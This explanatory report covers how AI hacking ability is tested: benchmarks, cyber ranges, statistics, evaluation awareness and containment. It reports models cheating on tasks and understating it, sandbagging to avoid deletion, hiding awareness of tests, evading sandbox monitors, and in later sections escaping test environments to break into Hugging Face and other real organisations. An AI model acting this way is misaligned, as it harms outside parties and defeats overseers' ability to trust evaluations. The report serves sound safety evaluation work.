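An exploit benchmark tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. Testers give the model the faulty program and information about the flaw. The flaws are real, and maintainers have usually fixed them already, but success is still worrying because many owners are slow to install patches. The benchmark does not test whether the model can find a flaw or get the exploit onto a victim's machine.

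Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Testers check 16 milestones for each flaw, from reaching the faulty code to making the program run whatever commands the attacker wants. A complete exploit earns full marks. Anthropic notes that every language model on the benchmark's leaderboard could at least reach or trigger the flaws, so even a model that never completes an exploit scores above zero.

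In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK institute tested Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot planned to publish its weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking a month earlier (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The 32% reflects partial credit and could be mistaken for a success rate. Kimi K3 did not complete an exploit for any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models completed 20 on average.

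The testers called the assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run. They had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so its score is also a fair guide to what an ordinary user could get it to do.

By September, Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI suspected that memory had helped. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and used a different public one.

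The new set that OpenAI built in response contains 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a limit on the number of turns held Sol back, and that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Using that higher score, Astra was about three times as successful as its predecessor, rather than the seven times suggested by the headline figures.

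The fall from 100% to 39% does not measure how much Astra had memorised. The newer flaws may be harder, and OpenAI warns that some may not permit a complete exploit. The scoring probably differs too. ExploitBench combines a model's results over several attempts at each flaw, while the score on the newer flaws is presumably an average over repeated attempts, since 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, not a whole number.

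OpenAI ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on several other tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8 | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, fresh set | Exploit 20 recent flaws in V8 | 5.5% (11.5% with fewer limits) | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in V8, Linux and other programs | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in two browser engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
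| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 4.5% | 45.5% |

ExploitGym is stricter than ExploitBench. It counts only complete exploits, and an AI judge rejects any that relies on a flaw other than the assigned one, so Astra's substitution would have received no credit. Sandbox Bench has only 22 challenges, but 21 involve zero-days, which Astra could not have read about.

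Anthropic's models scored lower than Astra on ExploitGym in September. Mythos 5.1 scored 30.4%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5 scored 22%. Opus 5 also scored 70% on ExploitBench, although Anthropic describes it as a general-purpose model not specifically trained for hacking. Improving a model's general ability can therefore also make it good at hacking, so developers have reason to test even models they never meant for security work.

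Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal hacking tests. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the next version, released on 9 November, better at discovering vulnerabilities and less likely to break out of its test environment. Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with safeguards added (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so testing Mythos 5.2 also measures the hacking ability that those safeguards have to contain.

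### Cyber ranges

A cyber range tests whether a model can carry an attack through many steps. Testers count how many steps the model completes and how often it finishes the whole attack. UK AISI's first range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck on the site's ordinary office systems, so the result shows little about whether it can attack industrial equipment.

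The institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished the Cooling Tower range before. Anthropic had not announced a new model between the two tests. A developer that keeps training a model after testing may release a more capable version than the one tested.

A small improvement in reliability can make a large difference on a long attack. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and one failure ends the attempt. A model that gets through each step 96.3% of the time will finish 30% of its attempts, while one that succeeds 98.4% of the time will finish 60%. Testers therefore learn more if they report the average number of steps completed as well as the number of complete attacks.

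Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed the attack once in 10 attempts. Yet it wrote no complete exploits on ExploitBench, so taking over a weak network evidently requires different skills from exploiting a modern browser. A developer that looked only at exploit scores would have missed Kimi K3's ability to take over a network. By July, four public closed models could also complete The Last Ones, but their developers, unlike Moonshot, can still withdraw them.

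These results apply to small, poorly defended networks. The model starts with access to the network, the network is designed to have a route to the end, no security staff respond, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. Getting into a network may be the harder part. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in China tested six AI systems on an open range, which other researchers can obtain and use to repeat the results. They tested breaking into exposed web applications separately from spreading through a network after a break-in.

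The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's coding scaffold, solved 16.1% of the break-in tasks and 31.7% of the tasks that began inside. With more specific hints, it solved 33% and 46.3%, which suggests that a person who knows the target could get much more out of the model than it achieves alone. UK AISI's original ranges include only tasks that begin inside. Liu and colleagues' range is public, so outsiders can check the scores, but developers can also train on it, deliberately or not.

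*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report on its outside tests of the model, found that Astra succeeded at every attempt in network attack simulation but at only 52% of attempts to evade detection, its weakest result. GPT-5.6 Sol evaded detection in 51% of attempts. Undefended ranges don't require a model to evade detection, so progress on them could exaggerate progress against a company with a watchful security team.

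UK AISI said in April that it would build ranges with real defences. It has since built one, Zero Energy, but that range has no security team watching the network.

### Tests that no longer separate models

Testers call a test saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. In June 2026, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported that three leading models scored within four points on a test called CyberGym, at 85.6%, 83.8% and 81.8%. On the harder ExploitGym, two of the same models were more than 13 points apart.

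When models score near the maximum on a test, the test can miss a dangerous advance. According to Epoch AI, many of the tests that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated in this way, so the two models looked similar. Newer tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits. A developer that relied on the older scores might have given both models the same safeguards.

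ExploitBench was useful for only months, since the first comparisons of those two models date from the spring and Astra had a perfect score by 1 September. When OpenAI added SRE-Bench to its tests, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra now differ only in time and cost.

OpenAI has retired CVE-Bench and the capture-the-flag test it used for assessing High ability, because both were saturated. Tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months", according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as reported in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's AI agents had surpassed every public hacking test within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. Armadin had decided by late 2025 that the public tests were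 "useless". Slater has an interest in dismissing the tests because he sells AI attacks on companies' defences as a service, but the scores support his view for the strongest models.

Saturated tests remain useful for weaker models. Kimi K3's failure to complete any exploit on one benchmark was informative, even though Astra solved the same benchmark completely six weeks later. Testers can often assess open-weight models with tests that are too easy for the best closed models, so a developer about to publish weights cannot justify skipping testing by saying that no suitable test exists.

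In December 2025 Irregular introduced *CyScenarioBench*, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out attacks with several stages, because models were nearing the maximum score on isolated tasks. Nine months later Astra had solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. Its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test could still separate those two models.

### Attacks on real software

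Irregular's second attempt, released in June 2026, uses current phones, databases, networks and other real systems. Testers plant no flaws, and they give the model a goal, such as reading a protected file, without telling it where to look. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that here too testers hide a flag, which the model can obtain only by achieving the goal. They also place markers that reveal partial progress, such as an app with an unusual name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably seen something it should not have been able to reach.

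The cost of this realism is that nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as the program's complexity and defences, and revises its estimate afterwards. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. By predicted difficulty, their success rates were:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
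| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and apart from Elite, GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on the Easy ones. The labels are therefore an unreliable guide to how difficult a target was for these models. The comparison between the two models is more reliable because both faced the same challenges. Both scored zero on Elite, but there were only seven Elite challenges, so it is quite uncertain how far they are from succeeding.

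Real systems also change as maintainers patch flaws and attackers publish new methods, so a challenge can become easier or harder within weeks. Irregular therefore compares models only if it tests them on the same version of the benchmark at the same time. A regulator could use FrontierCyber to check whether a new model is better at hacking than the last one, but could not rely on a fixed pass mark in law to represent the same level of ability a year later.

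Even here, the test setup can make a success look more complete than it is. One of Astra's zero-days was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off a protection that normally confines such an attack, so the exploit alone would not have taken over an ordinary user's browser.

OpenAI's experts went further, asking Astra to defeat all of a target's protections. Besides breaking into the browser, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in the core of a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, it used one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. Astra could search the web and divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself. An attacker with enough money could also run many copies at once, unless the safeguards stopped them.

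These results are the most direct evidence for the Critical designation, because the other tests mostly approximate attacks on hardened systems. They come from a few targets that OpenAI chose and has not named, to protect users who may not have patches yet. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, and nobody outside the two companies can examine the configurations to find out why the results differ.

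These expert assessments are also hard to repeat. Once a maintainer fixes the flaws, another model cannot face quite the same task, and if it fails, the fix may be the reason. A single success can show that an ability exists, but developers need a standard set of targets to measure how much one model has improved on another.

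## When can a test result be trusted?

A genuine success at writing an exploit shows that the model can do it. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may have been unlucky, had poor tools or been stopped too early. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that the testers had accidentally made impossible to solve, so failing it revealed nothing about the model's ability.

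A test score is therefore usually a lower bound, meaning the model can do at least that much. A developer that wants to claim a model is below a capability threshold needs an upper bound on the model's ability, which no single test provides.

Under the template by Goemans and colleagues, the developer has to show that the model failed the tasks, that the tasks represent real attacks, and that the testers followed good practice. The developer also has to list "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might be wrong. For example, the testers might have given the model too little computing power.

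A test result is easiest to trust when the model is far below the threshold and fails even the easy tasks. Close to the threshold, the result's reliability depends heavily on how many times the testers tried.

### How many attempts are enough

UK AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, its simulated company network, and the model completed three. The best estimate of its success rate is 30%, but the Wilson interval, a standard calculation, gives a 95% range of about 11% to 60%. If many testers repeated the test and calculated ranges this way, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate.

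Claude Opus 4.6 also had ten attempts, with the same computing budget, and completed none. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so ten failures rule out only rates above about 26% at the usual 95% standard. A true rate of 20% for both models would fit both results. The average number of steps completed, 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, is better evidence that Mythos Preview was stronger.

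A later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time, so the apparent doubling may not reflect a real improvement. Even GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy, 11 successes in 11 finished runs, shows only that it succeeds at least 76% of the time, at the 95% standard. The difference between 76% and 100% hardly matters for a decision about release.

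Low success rates matter more because an attacker can keep trying. Ruling out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence takes 299 straight failures, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Yet an attacker with a 1% chance on each independent try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The table uses a cost of $10 an attempt, roughly the average that UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives for long attempts at its narrow tasks.

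| True success rate | Failures in a row needed to rule it out | Cost of those attempts | Attacker's chance of succeeding within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $290 | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 59 | $590 | 99% |
| 1% | 299 | $2,990 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $29,950 | 10% |

These costs are for a single task, and a test may contain dozens. Cyber ranges cost more. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, and at that price 299 attempts would come to about $50,000.

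The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. If a model fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge, it will fail the same way every time, so hundreds of attempts will reveal no more than the first few. An attacker who hits that obstacle can supply the knowledge or choose another target. Testers therefore learn more by spreading a few hundred attempts over many tasks than by making them all at one task.

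### Effort and computing budget

Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance a model can give. It includes the instructions, tools and computing budget they provide. They usually set the budget as a limit on tokens or turns (the steps a model may take).

UK AISI and Irregular each gave models much larger budgets than usual on their own private hacking tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. UK AISI also added a tool that condensed the record of earlier work so that models could keep track of long attempts. According to UK AISI, recent models productively used 10 to 50 times the typical budget. They solved about 8% of its tasks only after passing 10 million tokens, so testers who stopped there would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

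In UK AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points, which makes thorough testing expensive. If a model solves 20% of tasks with 5 million tokens and each doubling adds four points, reaching 36% takes four doublings, or 80 million tokens. The testers would have to pay for 16 times as many tokens to get a score less than twice as high.

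Token budgets can also determine whether a model reaches a threshold. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models' time horizon, the length of hacking task they complete 80% of the time, is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If a developer had set its threshold at tasks that take an expert eight hours, the same models would fall below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one. The larger budget also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. That difference would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five.

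Repeating a test makes an estimate more precise only for the conditions of that test. No model that UK AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who set a limit of 10 million could have seen 299 failures in a row and wrongly concluded that the models were incapable of the attack.

Testers can check whether a token budget is large enough by plotting success against tokens used. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau on two cyber ranges among seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. By contrast, on a test of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, probably because a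 model can't test medical advice the way it can test an exploit by running it.

Irregular has proposed another measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is very small, because the model hardly ever succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra money mostly prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point indicates the most economical budget for testing and roughly what a thrifty criminal would pay. A hostile state might spend far more, so a claim that a model is below a threshold should not rest on tests at that budget.

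Jackson and colleagues list one threshold that names a budget. Magic asks whether a malicious but talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power would have "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. At $10 an attempt, that budget buys 100,000 attempts, so a success rate of one in 100,000 would give the attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out that rate by counting failures would take about 300,000 attempts without a success. Nobody will run that many, so a developer would have to argue from other evidence, such as a curve that has levelled off or failure on much easier tasks.

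Unequal elicitation can distort comparisons between models too. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that UK AISI may have slightly underestimated open-weight models because it had not tuned them for the tests. It also reports that a model may fail a cyber range because it hacks poorly or because it can't sustain a long plan, and the result doesn't show which. The distinction matters because a person or a better scaffold could do the planning for a model that hacks well.

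### Unseen tasks and genuine successes

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The most direct remedy is to test models on fresh flaws, as OpenAI did when it retested Astra. But once a maintainer discloses a flaw, descriptions of it can enter the next model's training data, so testers need a steady supply of new ones.

Testers could run an older model, whose training ended before either set became public, to find out whether a drop in score like Astra's reflects harder tasks or less help from memory. If the older model also does worse on the fresh set, the fresh tasks are harder. If it does equally well on both sets, the newer model's score probably dropped because memory helped it less. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also fell sharply on OpenAI's fresh set, but that model may have seen some of the old flaws too.

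Private tasks, such as those UK AISI and Irregular use, stay out of training data as long as nobody leaks them, but outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. A testing organisation can keep some tasks private and publish comparable examples, or publish the whole set after retiring it.

Exploits that a model remembers still work against systems whose owners haven't installed patches, so its score on old flaws is relevant to the risk those owners face. Its score on fresh flaws indicates whether it could work out an attack that nobody has published, and averaging the two scores hides both pieces of information.

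Models also take shortcuts during tests. UK AISI defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal, with or without intent to deceive. Every model it checked for cheating on hacking tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time, for instance by searching the internet for the solution. The rate of cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model capability.

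Asking a model whether it cheated is not enough to establish whether it did. When UK AISI asked, models described the attempts as wrong less than half of the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. The institute uses another AI model to search for cheating, and people read the transcripts behind its published scores. It knows of no successful cheating that has inflated those scores. Checking takes time and may still not make a test's results trustworthy, as METR found when cheating badly affected its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

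### Comparison with people

Many thresholds refer to human skill, so testers need to know how well people perform on the same tasks. UK AISI relied on expert estimates for most of its narrow tasks. For its six longest tasks, it had only a few timings, and another group of experts might have been faster or slower.

If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, a 14-hour horizon would really be a 7-hour one. The estimated doubling time would not change, because the error would affect every model equally. Errors that affect only the long tasks are worse, because they distort the trend for the newest models. To check whether its doubling time depended on any single model, UK AISI left out one model at a time. The estimate, which was 4.7 months before Mythos Preview, stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

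Some thresholds call for much longer comparisons than any of these. Jackson and colleagues quote one of Meta's, which concerns flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find. A tester applying this wording would have to pay several teams for a month each or rely on estimates, and should report which method they used.

A comparison is fair only if the people have suitable tools, enough time and a reason to try hard. For a test of uplift, those tools should include older AI models.

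### Targets with active defenders

UK AISI's cyber ranges had no active defenders as of mid-2026, so success on one doesn't show whether a model could also succeed against a security team trying to stop it.

A failure on an undefended range can be more useful than a success. A model that cannot take over an easy network, even with a generous budget and good tools, is unlikely to take over a similar network that is defended. These ranges can therefore support a claim that a weak model is below a threshold, although they are now too easy for the strongest models.

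Testers can make targets more realistic by copying real ones. UK AISI ran several frontier models against a staging environment, a separate copy of a live system with the same detection and defences. All the models found flaws worth patching. A break-in that sets off an alarm within a minute is much less dangerous than one that goes unnoticed for a month, so the most useful measures for attacks on a defended target include how often the defenders notice and how long they take to respond, as well as how often the model succeeds.

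Realistic targets make failures harder to interpret, because a good security team can defeat a very capable model. Testing the same model with and without the defenders would show how much of the protection came from them.

### Rules, repetition and failed runs

Testers should set the threshold and the rules for applying it before they see any results. OpenAI published its Critical threshold more than a year before it tested Astra, so it could not have fitted the wording to the outcome. But the wording did not specify which tests would count or what score would be enough. Astra's scores on OpenAI's exploit tests in September ranged from 39% to 100%, so anyone who chose the test and the pass mark afterwards could have argued either that Astra had reached the threshold or that it had not.

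Jackson and colleagues want quantitative thresholds so that developers know when a model is getting close to one. But if the test is badly chosen, a model can reach or miss a preset number for reasons unrelated to its hacking ability. A developer could still use its judgement, with less room for convenient choices, if it published the tasks, budgets and pass marks before testing and explained any departure from them.

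An outside team can repeat a test exactly to catch errors that the original testers missed in running or scoring it. It can also use different tasks to check whether the finding depended on the first set. For example, UK AISI and Irregular used different private tasks and different kinds of limit on computing budgets, and both found that success rose with the budget. Their agreement supports the general pattern but doesn't confirm any particular success rate, and UK AISI says the samples were too small to estimate those rates precisely.

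Reports also have to account for every run, including those that failed, stopped early or never began, because the choice of which runs to count can change a result a great deal. In one UK AISI test, a monitor watched models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm. That figure leaves out refusals, which made up 64% of the model's runs across the experiment. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm in about 16% of all runs there.

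The 45% figure is the better guide to the model's ability, since someone might find a way around the refusals, while the 16% figure is closer to what happened when the testers simply asked. Because the first is nearly three times the second, a report that gave only one could mislead readers about how dangerous the model is.

Different models may also get different numbers of runs. On The Last Ones, UK AISI gave some older models 15 runs each with up to 10 million tokens but only five each with up to 100 million. It reports these counts beside the results, so readers can see which figures are based on fewer runs.

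### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model chooses to behave. The model may have considered this without believing it, and even belief would not show that it acted differently as a result.

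Models can behave very differently when they know they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that models misbehaved covertly more often when researchers removed their awareness of the test and less often when researchers added it. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% when the instructions said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used only one kind of task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

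In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' safety decisions in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured moved the results substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. A model's guess about the purpose of a test may therefore affect its results more than whether it knows it is being tested.

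Developers do not always publish enough to show how much a model's behavior changes when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic reviewed transcripts of Mythos 5.2 with tools that examine a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognized the test.

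Tests of hacking ability are less vulnerable to a model's awareness that it is being tested. That awareness doesn't give the model the skill to write a working exploit, so a genuine success still proves the ability. Most such tests openly give the model a hacking task anyway. Awareness might raise a score a little if the model infers that the testers planted a flaw and so searches longer than it would in real software.

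The 96% figure is therefore no reason to discount successful attacks by Astra or any other model. It matters for failures, because a model that recognises a test of dangerous ability could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a published case in which a model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Nobody had told it to preserve itself. The case shows that deliberate underperformance is possible, but not how common it is or that any model has done it in a pre-release hacking test.

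Testers cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. IAPS cites tests by UK AISI in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. Reading a model's reasoning may also become less informative. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

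A model's failure on tasks its predecessor could do is a possible warning sign, but a weak one by itself. UK AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Testers would have more reason for suspicion if a model did badly only on tasks that looked like tests of dangerous ability, but did well on ordinary programming that needs the same skills. They could then present the task differently, keep its difficulty the same and see whether the score rises.

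A developer that says its model is too weak to be dangerous should explain how it checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests. This explanation is unnecessary if the developer has already found dangerous ability, unless it also claims that the model can do nothing worse.

### What a public test report should state

UK AISI has asked testers to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a test that stopped too soon. Some organisations publish these limits, but not consistently. Testers also have to say which safeguards they turned off and whether the model could use the open internet, as it could in some UK AISI tests.

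Testers may have to withhold details of flaws that nobody has patched yet. They can still state:

- the exact version of the model, the dates of the test and the date on which the model's training data ends
- the active safeguards, the model's access to the internet and any help from people
- the scaffold and tools, and how much work went into improving them for this model
- the limits on tokens, turns, time and money, and whether success was still rising when the test stopped
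- the number of attempts at each task, with separate counts of successes, failures, refusals and excluded runs, and the reason for each exclusion
- a 95% range for each success rate, and how far the unsuccessful attempts got
- when each task became public, if it did, and how the testers checked for contamination
- how the testers confirmed that successes were genuine, and how often they found cheating
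- how many people attempted the same tasks, how skilled they were, what tools they had and which human times are estimates
- the protections on each target, and whether anyone was trying to detect or stop the attack
- the threshold and pass marks, the date on which the developer fixed them and any later changes
- who ran the tests, who paid for them and whether an outside team has repeated them
- how the testers looked for evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, and what they found
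- for any claim that the model is below a threshold, the highest success rate that the results still allow and the most plausible ways in which the claim could be wrong

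## Can hacking ability be tested without causing harm?

A thorough test of hacking ability is dangerous because testers switch off a model's safeguards and let it attack hard targets repeatedly before release, when they know least about the model. Such a test is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and several tests in the summer of 2026 were not appropriately contained.

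### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, on ExploitGym, the benchmark of known software flaws. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it ran them without the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products, in order to measure their full ability. The models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the benchmark's answers.

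According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers, though OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. When the disclosure was published on 16 July, Hugging Face was still checking whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data.

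Hugging Face's staff discovered and stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about the accident in its test, though they did not yet know whose models were responsible. OpenAI's security team noticed something unusual on 19 July, eight days after the models first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and connected it to the attack a day later.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not applied them to these tests. It estimates its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In late May, one of its teams had also seen a model reach the internet without permission, and OpenAI admits it was too slow to act on such early signs.

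The difficulty of the test contributed too. It included 198 tasks, about a fifth of the total, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The models discussed some tasks with each other, which they were not supposed to do, and 93% of those tasks were among the 198. Testers need very hard tasks to avoid saturation, but a model that never stops trying may respond to an impossible task by looking for a way around it. OpenAI says the break-in did not improve the models' scores.

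Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the machines that the models had taken over and began replacing its credentials. Its investigators tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because these contained real attack commands. The company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders.

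OpenAI locked away the research model, paused some training and changed how it runs tests. On 7 August it announced isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools, and promised to recommend security controls to outside testers for their riskier work. On 18 August it wrote that its networks must now be arranged so that one compromised program does not give access to the internet or to other internal systems. The company also made monitoring compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is tested with tools. It was also drawing up clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

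### Accidents at other testers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in one case reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside testing company that built the test environments, had left it on. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed the break-in.

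Other developers used Irregular too. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models attacked a real website because a fictional target happened to have the same name. A Meta model also reached outside systems, according to The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes*.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs out of 122 in which models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In the worst case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. The institute found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, about a fifth of its 43 runs.

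Anthropic's break-in rate was far lower, about one in 23,500 runs. But ruling out a 1% success rate on each of 30 tasks could take almost 9,000 runs, which at Anthropic's rate would carry about a 32% chance of at least one break-in.

This calculation treats every run as equally risky, but accidents cluster in badly set up tasks. Four of Anthropic's six runs came from a single scenario. Checking each scenario carefully should therefore prevent more accidents than cutting the number of runs, without making the measurement less precise.

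### Which protections a tester can keep

Testers have to turn off refusals and misuse filters, because these hide the ability that the test is supposed to measure. They can leave on a monitor that stops the model from attacking anything outside the test, because it should not affect how well the model attacks the permitted target. In the July tests, OpenAI ran its models without either kind of protection.

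Such a monitor is hard to build because nearly everything a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says existing tools flag most of the actions the models are supposed to take. The accidents happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, so checking only the start of each run would miss most of them. Anthropic wants testers to give the monitor a description of what the test permits, so that it can distinguish an attack on the practice target from the same attack on an outsider's system.

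A tester can also give the model better instructions. OpenAI found that running models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and scaffold could make them over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around ExploitGym. This helps measurement only if the models still score as well on the permitted targets.

Whether to allow internet access is a harder choice. Irregular argues that some tests need it because real attackers use the internet, and a model without it may fail because it lacks a tool that any criminal could download. But a model with internet access can look up the answers, so a success is more trustworthy when the model is isolated. UK AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access each time, and it is building controls that allow some connections and block others.

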